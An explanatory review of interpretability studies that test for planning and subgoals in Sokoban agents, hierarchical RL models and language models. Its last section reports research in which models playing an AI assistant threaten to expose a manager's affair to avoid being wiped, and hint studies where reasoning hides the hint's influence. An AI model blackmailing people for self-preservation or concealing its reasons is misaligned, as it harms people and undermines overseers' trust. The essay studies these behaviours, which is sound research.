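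Pushing the box out of the way is also a promising candidate for a subgoal because the game gives no reward for it. But the edit may have worked only by ruling out the bad push. If the agent is trying to clear the entrance, it should find another way to move the box when the usual sideways push is blocked.

### Harder levels and imposed plans

Bush and colleagues made their levels by hand, so their edits might not have worked in ordinary play. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a network of the same design on standard hard levels. Their probe for box directions could predict at least 90% of pushes 50 moves ahead. They also trained probes to predict the next box and the next target. They then edited the activations to change each probe's prediction and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

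| Probe | Accuracy of prediction (F1 score, out of 100) | Behaviour followed the edit, average | Behaviour followed the edit, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For box directions, the best case counts an edit as successful if the agent followed any alternative direction without getting the box obviously stuck.

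The next box and the next target seem much more like subgoals than a single push does. The network's activations carry information about both, but editing that information had little effect. Perhaps the network doesn't choose a box or target as a separate step, and the order follows from the routes. Or it may make such a choice but store it in a form that the edits missed.

The network also tended to undo bad plans. The experimenters could lock the agent into either of two equally good routes, but when they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. Edits that would have left a box stuck against a wall often failed altogether. We would expect this of an agent that works to get boxes onto targets, but it may also be that the edits left part of the old plan in place, as happened with the carry in Quirke and colleagues' addition networks.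 Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square at a time, and they point out that the activations for other squares still contained contradictory information.

### Pacing to gain time

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such circles, most of them starting in the first five moves of a level. They argue that the network is gaining time to plan. If so, time is an outcome it pursues to solve the level, and it should stop circling if it is given that time without having to move.

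That is roughly what happened. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for six moves at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also waited until the agent was about to walk in a circle and made it stand still for as many moves as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent's next 30 or more moves were the same ones it would have made after the circle.

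The decoded plans support this explanation. At the start of a circle, the plan matched the agent's later behaviour less well than at comparable moments elsewhere, scoring 51 compared with 68. The score then rose by 0.96 points per move during circles, compared with 0.60 at other times.

So pacing passes a counterfactual test, because it mostly stops when the network is given the time. But a simple rule could produce the same result. A network that avoids pushing boxes until its plan is nearly complete would walk about until then, without needing to represent or seek time.

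Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These networks stood still more and walked in circles less, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. This shows that training favours whichever way of delaying carries the smaller penalty. It doesn't show that a trained network would switch to another way if its usual one were blocked. To test that, one could start the agent somewhere too cramped to pace and see whether it delays in another way, such as by making harmless pushes.

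### How the routes grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced what the probes had detected to quite simple signals in the network's channels. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 as *path channels*. In a channel for pushing boxes down, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box down from there. Short-term path channels cover about the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves further ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

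To test whether the network needs these stored paths, the experimenters erased what channels had kept from earlier moves but left them able to respond to the board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the number of channels could explain part of that difference, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. The effect therefore depends on what the channels store, not only on how many are erased.

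Because the path channels are easy to read, Taufeeque and colleagues could also study the weights that connect them. The network uses *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A kernel determines how a number on one square depends on the numbers on the squares around it. If the agent is going to push a box right from one square, the box will arrive on the next square to the right. One kernel therefore raises the number for "right" on that next square, extending the path by a square. Other kernels extend paths backwards from targets or around corners. Together, the kernels encode what a push does to a box, so the network has learned part of a world model without anyone building one in.

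The same kernels also prune paths. A wall produces negative numbers in the path channels, and the kernels pass these back along the path, which erases its last few squares. In one large level, a path growing back from the target went up a passage, turned and ran into a wall. The negative numbers spread back to the last junction, where a different branch grew and met the path from the box. When the experimenters forced the numbers at the wall positive, the planned route went straight through the wall. They made the same change in 512 levels, at other places where a path was about to shrink. This prevented the shrinking in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where other mechanisms also remove paths.

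In one of those mechanisms, directions compete. When two routes leave the same square, the channel with the higher number suppresses the other. After the experimenters ablated the kernels connecting two such channels, both routes stayed active.

An experiment on this competition shows that the agent's tendency to take the shortest route is a by-product, though it is easily mistaken for a goal because the agent loses 0.1 points with every move. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network off with two partly written routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The agent took the longer route because the path along it reached the target with a higher number. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the agent took the shorter. Its choice depends on which path connects first and how strongly. Short paths usually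 connect first, so the agent usually takes them, but the path channels don't represent length at all.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked whether their findings were specific to the original network by examining four more they had trained from different random starting points. All four had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. All five networks have the same design and play the same game, though Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design.

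Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The 2024 study was more cautious. It found no sign that the network assigns values to several plans and picks the best, though it reported low confidence in that negative result. The later study makes a good case that routes compete and that the network discards those that run into obstacles, but it can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. One would most expect to find subgoals in that decision, because placing boxes in the wrong order can stop others from reaching their targets.

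### Plan elements and subgoals

A *plan element* is an entry in a system's representation of what it will do. The arrow for pushing a box right from a certain square is a plan element, and it causes the push. But if a wall blocks the push, the network deletes the arrow and doesn't tend to bring about that push by other means. The same may be true of a move that a chess network anticipates two turns ahead. Showing that the move is a subgoal would require evidence that the network works to make it possible.

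A box's arrival on a particular target is a better candidate for a subgoal. When a wall blocks the route, the network changes the route but keeps the target. It can also abandon the route if another box needs that target. This is some evidence of both robustness and counterfactual pursuit, though much of it comes from a few examples in specially designed levels.

The network may not keep a box assigned to a target, however. After a wall has erased part of a route, new paths grow from the box and from every free target. The box's path may join the one from the old target only because that target is still the easiest to reach. An experimenter could test this by writing in a different target for a box, ending the edit, and then blocking the new route. The network would find another way to the new target if it had adopted that target, but would return to its original plan if it had only been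 following the written-in route. The Sokoban studies do not include this test, and the weak effects of editing the next target suggest that it would first require a better way to change a box's destination.

A further problem is that putting a box on a target may be a final goal rather than a subgoal. In training, the network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it put on a target. It could have learned to value placing boxes for its own sake, as Langosco and colleagues' maze agent may have learned to value keys.

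In the corridor levels, the agent passes up an easy point to finish the level when it has time to plan. An agent pursuing only the largest possible number of boxes on targets would do the same, so these levels don't settle the question.

A level that the agent cannot finish would be more informative. Suppose one box is stuck in a corner and the other three are free. The level runs until time is up, and the agent incurs a penalty for each move whether or not it pushes a box. An agent that valued having boxes on targets for its own sake would place the other three, while one that valued it only as a means to finishing would have no reason to. Taufeeque and colleagues mention in the 2024 study that the network walks in circles until the time limit when a level has become impossible. If it does so while it could still place a box, that would be evidence that placing boxes is only a means. If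 it first places every box it can, it probably values placing them for its own sake.

### Colours in a new order

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) used two tasks whose subgoals were known in advance. In one, an agent on a seven-by-seven grid had to step on coloured squares in a given order, and stepping on a wrong colour ended the run. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot had to do the same on a smaller grid while controlling each of its eight joints.

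The researchers recorded what expert agents saw and did in these tasks, and trained networks to predict each expert's next action. Most of the networks also learned to predict what the expert would see next. The recordings did not include the rewards or identify the colours the expert was supposed to visit.

The networks nevertheless came to represent where the expert was going. The grid task had four possible subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit one after the other, and each training task was a sequence of three subgoals. A linear probe identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time from the network's early layers and about 50% of the time from the middle layers onwards, compared with about 25% for guessing. A perfect score was probably impossible, because an observer often can't tell where an expert is heading until it has moved. The probe gave the correct subgoal a higher probability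 as the expert went on.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a *controller* for each subgoal while keeping the network's own weights fixed. At one layer, the controller replaces the activations *e* with

*e* + *Ue*,

where *U* is a table of learned weights. When the controller for a subgoal is on, and the agent carries out the actions that the network predicts, it heads for that subgoal. The researchers switched the controllers on by hand, one after another, in orders that had not occurred in training. On the grid, the new task had 12 colours in sequence, while the training tasks had six. The agents succeeded at a high rate, and the controllers worked best near the middle of the network.

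In these runs, the researchers decided when each subgoal should end. They next trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to do so without being told what the subgoals were. At each moment, it proposes a code that specifies a controller, and a switch *β* between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal to adopt:

new code = *β* × proposed code + (1 − *β*) × old code.

The old controller stays on when *β* is close to 0, and a new one takes over when *β* is close to 1. After training, *β* stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to near 1 when the expert turned to its next subgoal. It thus acts as an option's stopping condition without anyone having had to specify one.

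The metacontroller learned this with access to the expert's whole run, including later steps. To use it on new tasks, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the part that used this future information with a policy that chose codes using only past activations. They trained this policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing a whole sequence, and it learned to do so reliably. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the network's individual actions did not succeed within a million runs. The network had already learned to predict the experts, but it began with only about a one-in-a-million chance of getting the new sequence right.

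A metacontroller trained together with the main network also failed. It usually switched once at the start of a run and never again. This suggests that learning to predict the experts had already organised the main network's activations around subgoals, and that training the network further disrupted this organisation.

The researchers collected the codes that were active when the robot reached a given colour. They then switched one on partway through a different run, when the robot might be going somewhere else. The robot reached the chosen colour in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without the intervention. In training, the robot never had to go from one particular colour directly to a certain other one. Switching on the code raised the success rate for that step from 10% to 24%. In some runs the robot turned round and went back, which the experts rarely did.

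These effects are modest, partly because the codes came from runs in which the metacontroller had picked them at random. Still, the same code worked from different positions and on different layouts, so it doesn't just replay a fixed series of movements. In Nagel's terms, the pursuit of a colour is somewhat plastic.

The learned stopping provides less evidence about whether the colours are subgoals. In these tasks the agent needed every colour in the sequence, so a switch that responds only to arrival would work. To test whether the switch also responds when a colour stops being useful, one could cancel the need for blue while the agent is on its way there and see whether the switch moves it on to the next colour.

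### Whose subgoal is it?

When the robot walks to blue, the subgoal might belong to the expert the network learned from, the network itself, or whatever switched on the controller.

It is less clear than it seems that the robot's expert had reaching the next colour as a subgoal. To train the expert, the researchers gave it an arrow for each square, showing the shortest way to the next colour, and rewarded it for moving in that direction. The expert could do well by following the arrows, without keeping track of any colour. Only the program that drew the arrows had to use the next colour's location. The network never saw the arrows, so it had to infer the destination from the expert's movements.

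The network's representation of the destination starts out as a forecast that the expert is heading for blue, which helps predict the expert's next step. In Yetman's terms, this state is like a map, not a shopping list. But when the network's predictions drive the robot, the forecast helps make itself true. The network predicts a step towards blue, the robot takes it, and the step becomes further evidence that the robot is going to blue.

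One could test whether this is pursuit by moving the robot halfway through its route so that it faces red and has already taken a few steps towards it. A network that was only forecasting should predict that the robot will go to red and continue that way, whereas one pursuing blue should turn back.

When a controller is on, the robot sometimes turns back. The controller apparently keeps the destination fixed even when the robot's recent movements point elsewhere. It cannot find blue by itself, because it only makes the same linear change to whatever activations it receives, so the network still supplies the route.

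After reinforcement learning, it is therefore most natural to attribute the subgoal to the whole system. The policy selects blue because blue is part of a sequence that earns a reward, the network finds the way there, and the switch ends the pursuit when the robot arrives. When the researchers switch the controllers on by hand, the robot may walk to blue in exactly the same way, but the researchers supply the reason for going to blue before red.

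## Interventions on planning in language models

The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas before it answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When it finishes a couplet about a carrot, it represents "rabbit" before it writes the line that ends in that word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed each of these representations, and the output changed too. Both representations therefore affect what the model writes, but only the "rabbit" representation shapes the words leading up to the one that ends the line.

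### Texas and "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, a *transcoder*, to imitate part of Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features. They used it to draw graphs of which features promote which others on a given prompt. Because a graph describes the imitation rather than the model, they tested it by suppressing or activating the same features in the model itself. They could satisfactorily explain only about a quarter of the prompts they tried with these graphs, and the cases they report come from that quarter.

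In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

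So the model uses its representation of the state, even when that representation is wrong. The same is true of the carried 1 in an addition network, and Texas looks like a step for the same reason. Dallas produces it, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model works to bring it about. The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin, alongside the one through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found another such step when the model worked out (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but when other features indicate that there is more to calculate, the 4 + 5 features also feed the 9 into the next stage, and the model answers 27.

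The couplet begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model more likely to end the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it, producing "His hunger was a powerful habit". The graph suggests that the "rabbit" features promote features for making comparisons, which lead to "like a".

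Lindsey and colleagues took 25 other poems and activated the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot couplet, the same kind of steering had an effect at the line break but at no other token.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them in the others or because the model doesn't always plan. One of their examples of success is "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which the model wrote when they activated the "rabbit" feature. That feature may represent the animal rather than the word.

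In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe its activations in words and another to turn the description back into activations. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and steered the model with the difference between the activations produced from the original and edited descriptions. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", but others made little sense, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens,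 or may matter most at a layer they did not steer.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen based their two conditions for planning on the rhyme experiments. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and must also influence the words before it (backward planning). The Texas representation meets neither condition, because the model never writes "Texas".

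Hanna and Ameisen looked for both conditions in the choice between "a" and "an". For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". They gave 458 descriptions of jobs and objects to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The noun took "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105.

Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but the two smallest did so by always writing "a". Models with 4 and 8 billion weights got some of the "an" cases right, and only the largest model got more than 80% of them right.

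Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for the upcoming noun that were already active before the article. Setting these features to zero on prompts the model had got right made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on prompts it had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Amplifying random features didn't help.

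Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". Since "a" is far more common in English, the model probably writes "a" unless something pushes it towards "an". It may represent "therapist" just as early as "accountant", but it would have written "a" anyway. A representation of a later word can therefore be present and accurate without causing the model to choose the word before it.

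Most of the noun features' effect on the article passes through other features, including ones for saying "a" or "an". A simpler explanation of the "an" results would be that the feature for "accountant" directly raises the probability of "an" because the two are associated. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features again but froze all the others, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing them then did less harm, and amplifying them made the right article less likely as often as more likely.

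Another objection is that the model may store "an accountant" as a single phrase, in which case it could start the phrase with "an" without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply with arithmetic problems, such as one in which all but one of a group of dogs leave. Depending on the answer, the model has to write "there is 1" or "there are 3", and it's much less plausible that it stores "is 1 dog left" as a unit. Models with at least 8 billion weights always wrote "is" when it was correct. Features for "1" promoted features for "is", and zeroing or amplifying the "1" features changed the choice of verb, again mostly through other features.

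The reply is good but not decisive, since "is 1" could also be a familiar pair. Results from other languages are mixed. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does in "four head of cattle". In tests on ten Chinese sentences, replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the second noun's measure word between 20% and 52% of the time, and larger models generally did better. The same approach failed for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", mainly because the models had few features for the upcoming noun.

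### Couplets and stories

In all these cases the model has to anticipate only the word after next. Hanna and Ameisen also had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, where the rhyme is several words away. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but its graphs suggest that it usually wrote most of the line without using the rhyme. Towards the end, features that respond to the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and bring the rhyme's sound forward. Suppressing these features in couplets that had rhymed reduced the rhyme rate to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Amplifying them early in the line made those models rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

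Researchers tested for planning by suppressing the features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line and activating features for a different sound. The two largest models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is forward planning, at least of the rhyme's sound. The words before the rhyme also changed, by more than random variation between samples would explain.

But those words may have changed without suiting the new rhyme any better. To check, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so they concluded that there was little backward planning in these couplets.

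In a small minority of couplets, however, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active shortly before the models wrote it. Hanna and Ameisen activated features like this while the models continued sentences from children's stories. In one story, activating the "night" feature changed "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" produced phrases such as "a recurring dream". Larger models adapted their wording more often, but even in the largest, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and led up to the word suitably. This backward planning covered a short phrase rather than a whole line.

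### Why other studies reached different verdicts

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including several from the Qwen3 family, and concluded that this kind of planning is universal. They steered each model from one rhyme towards another at the end of the first line. After the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Google's Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

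To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. If the model had planned the second line around its rhyme, it should tend to supply a word with that rhyme even without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led the models to supply that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led them to supply the original one.

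The apparent conflict with Hanna and Ameisen may come from a difference between the two tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word. The steering could mask a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so even a small contribution would show. However, a line would also pass their test if only its last few words led up to the rhyme, as "bathed in a golden" leads up to "light". Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning over that distance.

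Evidence from inside Gemma2 9B fits this reading. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. In four couplets, patching only these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the model's preference at a point where two wordings were possible. Throughout the second line, the heads attend to the first, but they usually affect the next word only towards the end.

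*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* sets different conditions for planning. A feature must point towards a later word, and subtracting it must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the output. The study tested Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, on the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met the conditions. Its features for "habit" mattered only immediately before it wrote that word, so the model seems to have improvised.

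*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) supports this conclusion. In one four-line poem with the last word missing, activating a feature for "around" raised that word's probability in Gemma 2 2B from almost nothing to 46%. This worked only at the final token of the prompt, which was too late to affect the words leading up to the rhyme. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in either Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B.

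The detection study did find planning when Gemma-2-2B wrote code. Of 60 tasks the model solved, the study classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the rest neither label. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. Before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature already pointed to the "1" that it would write eight tokens later to pick out the second item. When the experimenters suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The comma makes sense only if a sorting rule follows, so this is a convincing case of a plan for a later token shaping an earlier one.

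Another of the study's cases is weaker evidence. The model had to write code to compute a certain kind of number, and the relevant feature for "2" was active on a word in the task description, long before the code began. Suppressing the feature made the model switch to a different, incorrect method. This result meets the study's conditions, which require the earlier words to change but don't require the change to suit something else. The suppression may simply have damaged the model's understanding of the task.

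| Study | Models | Test of whether a later word shapes earlier ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing one planned word changes the wording to suit another | Planned words in about half of the poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | The altered wording makes the new rhyme easier to reach | Little in couplets |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion weights | The wording leads to the rhyme more often than chance, without the first line | Passed by every model |
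| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing a feature for a later word removes it and changes words before it | None in one couplet, 13 of 60 coding tasks |

The studies also differ in what they changed. Lindsey and colleagues swapped single words, while the couplet experiments on open models mostly swapped sounds, which a model can carry forward before it has chosen a word. To test whether models choose the word itself, Maar and colleagues gave them a first line ending in "tight" and, at the line break, steered between the rhyming words "night" and "light". This changed the chance of getting a particular word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Gemma3 27B is also the only model in which Ma and Rui could redirect the rhyme by patching the line break. Larger models may therefore settle on a word early where smaller ones carry only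 a sound, though the steering experiment used only a handful of prompts.

Maar and colleagues also report planning for articles in all 23 models. For instance, they steered a model away from "an eye" and towards "a heart" while it read the question, and "a" became more common in its answers. This evidence is weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's because each pair contrasted a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so the steering could have promoted the article directly as well as the noun.

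A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B suggests that this can happen. When the answer to a sum was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb from "is" to "are" about half the time but never changed the number. When the answer was 3, steering towards 1 changed the number to 1 about 9% of the time on average, and 58% of the time for one question.

Training may explain some of the differences between models. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model in its first stage of training always receives the correct previous words. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the mistake is penalized very little. A model that learns from its own outputs must continue from its mistakes, so this kind of training may encourage planning more. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found more planning in models that had received further training to follow instructions.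 In the detection study, the version of Gemma-2-2B without that training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It still planned in many of these, sometimes for the wrong token.

### Whether the planned word is a subgoal

The planned word clearly meets the criterion of internal representation. The model carries information about "rabbit" before writing the word and uses that information, and inserting "green" where the line needs a rhyme for "light" misleads the model. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features for planned words seem to stand for the word in any context, whether or not the model is planning. Nothing about the "accountant" feature itself marks it as a target, so the evidence that it is one must come from how the model uses it.

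Evidence of persistence across contexts is mixed. The "green" feature came from one poem and worked in many others, but only because the experimenters activated it. Without intervention, Claude 3.5 Haiku showed signs of a planned word in only about half of the poems, and Gemma-2-2B planned in some coding tasks and improvised in similar ones. But a subgoal needn't persist in every context. A poet who wants "rabbit" for one couplet has no reason to want it in the next, though the goal of rhyming should persist.

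A model that pursues a word for its rhyme should drop the word when it no longer rhymes, according to the counterfactual test. In the "green" experiment, the model instead wrote towards a word that spoiled the couplet, but the experimenters had imposed that word. The result therefore shows only that the model follows a plan placed in its activations, not that it would keep a useless plan of its own.

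An observation by Maar and colleagues is more informative because it involves no steering. Gemma2 9B has a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature tended to be active at the line break after the first line but not after the second, when the couplet already had its rhyme. We would expect this if the model represents the rhyme because the couplet still lacks one. But the feature might instead respond to the layout of a half-finished couplet. One could check by giving the model the same first line and asking for a second line that doesn't rhyme.

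Robustness is the hardest criterion to judge. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model found another way to rhyme, which is some evidence that it pursues the rhyme and uses "rabbit" as a replaceable means. But "habit" was already active as an alternative, so the model may have produced a rhyme in the same way that an addition network with spare components still computes the carry when one component is removed. To test whether the model pursues "rabbit" itself, an experimenter would have to leave the "rabbit" features alone and block the wording that leads to it. For example, the experimenter could force the line to begin "His hunger was a powerful" and see whether the model still found a way to end with "rabbit".

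Hanna and Ameisen came close to testing whether a model will take a detour to reach an intended noun. They forced the wrong article and checked whether the model's next word was still that noun. In the best models it was 30% to 40% of the time, even though this produced ungrammatical phrases like "a accountant". This result counts against the idea that the model stores "an accountant" as one phrase, and it shows that a model can keep its choice of noun after a wrong article. But it doesn't show a detour, which would keep both the noun and the grammar, as in "a certified accountant". A test that checks only the next word would count that phrase as a failure.

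They also forced the wrong verb in the sums. Smaller models gave the right number anyway, as in "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion weights were much less accurate, and after a wrong "is" they tended to write "1" to match the verb, whatever the right answer was. A model that was working towards "3" could have written "there is a group of 3 dogs". Here the planned number behaved more like a forecast than a subgoal, because the model dropped it when the verb no longer fit.

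Maar and colleagues got a different result when they forced "is" on Gemma3 27B, which never switched its answer to "1". They ran this test to show that steering had changed the number directly and not just through the verb. They don't report whether the model found a grammatical way to give the right number.

In a better test, experimenters would force "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is", let the model write several more words, and count how often it still reached "accountant" grammatically, as in "a skilled accountant". They could then repeat this with the "accountant" features ablated. If the model produced such phrases much less often, that would be good evidence that the representation helps it find another way to reach the word.

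## Testing subgoals in written reasoning and agent behaviour

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and sometimes they state an aim in it. A model deciding how to reply to an email might write "My primary goal is survival." Such a sentence is much easier to find than a feature for "rabbit", but the model may not pursue the aim it states. It may write the sentence because the situation resembles a familiar kind of story, and then act for other reasons. It may also pursue an aim that it never mentions.

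### Deleting a sentence until it stays away

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four models in a fictional scenario. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm, and learns from the firm's emails that the firm will wipe Alex at 5pm, that only a manager called Kyle can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. The models sometimes threaten to expose him. For each model, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and sorted the sentences into kinds, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan and declaring that survival matters.

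One can measure a sentence's contribution by *resampling*: delete the sentence, have the model write on from that point many times, and see how often the outcome changes. But models often write much the same thing again a few lines later, so the outcome may stay the same even if the content matters. (Spare components caused a similar problem in the addition networks.) Macar and colleagues therefore measured each sentence's *resilience*:

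1. Delete the sentence and have the model write on from there.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If it is close enough, add one to the score, delete it too, and repeat from that point.
4. If it isn't, stop. The score is the number of times the content came back.

They then measured the effect on the decision using only runs in which nothing similar came back. For this they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

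*D* = Σ *P*(*a*) ln [*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)].

Here *a* stands for each of six kinds of response, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail. *P*(*a*) is the probability of that response after the sentence's content is removed, and *Q*(*a*) is its probability with the sentence in place. If the content makes no difference, *D* is 0. If there were only two responses, threatening Kyle and not threatening him, and removing the content cut the rate of threats from 50% to 20%, *D* would be about 0.19. A cut from 50% to 47% would give about 0.002.

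Declarations about survival had an effect of about 0.001 to 0.003. They were also the easiest kind of sentence to remove in all four models, and stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds of removal. Planning sentences were harder to remove and had larger effects. The simpler measure, which ignores repetition, had shown little difference between the kinds of sentence.

The researchers also inserted declarations about survival into the reasoning, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed. When they inserted handwritten sentences expressing things like doubt or ethical concern, the models ignored them about a quarter of the time. The models ignored sentences they had produced themselves at the same point in other attempts only 11% of the time, and some of these insertions eliminated blackmail altogether. So a handwritten edit may fail just because it doesn't fit the surrounding text.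 The result for declarations about survival is more convincing because they had almost no effect with either kind of insertion.

The large effect of planning sentences is less informative than it looks, because it partly follows from how the effect is measured. A typical planning sentence proposes threatening to expose Kyle's affair unless he cancels the wipe, and the model is unlikely to threaten him if nothing like that appears anywhere in its reasoning. Declarations about survival don't have this problem, because a model can easily blackmail Kyle without making one.

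That planning sentence also contains the aim of getting the wipe cancelled, and deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves this aim in place. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the declarations have little effect on behaviour, but weaker evidence that the models aren't trying to prevent the wipe. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether self-preservation is occurring, since a model's internal states may not match what it writes.

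A sentence's resilience also doesn't show that the model has a persistent aim. The emails mention that only Kyle can stop the wipe, so a model that rereads them will probably write this again, whatever its aim. Testing whether the model is trying to stop the wipe would require changing the situation. If the power to cancel passed from Kyle to a colleague, a model with that aim should turn to the colleague instead. If the firm called off the wipe, such a model should leave Kyle alone.

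### Reasons that the reasoning leaves out

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one they found reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

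The hint apparently influenced many small choices throughout the reasoning, including how often the model reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint. Although a hint isn't an aim, an unstated aim could affect reasoning in the same diffuse way, and deleting any single sentence would then not remove its influence.

Models can also give reasons that matter less than they suggest. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files showed that its main client used its product to watch and target an ethnic minority. The model added a warning in 65% of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

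The model gave many reasons for its warnings, including legal duties and the interests of investors. Aditya and Gerson removed the material behind each reason in turn. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. This was about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several kinds of material at once. Some reasons had no visible effect until the stronger ones were gone. This fits Ward and colleagues' point that several outcomes can together be the reason for an action when none is enough alone.

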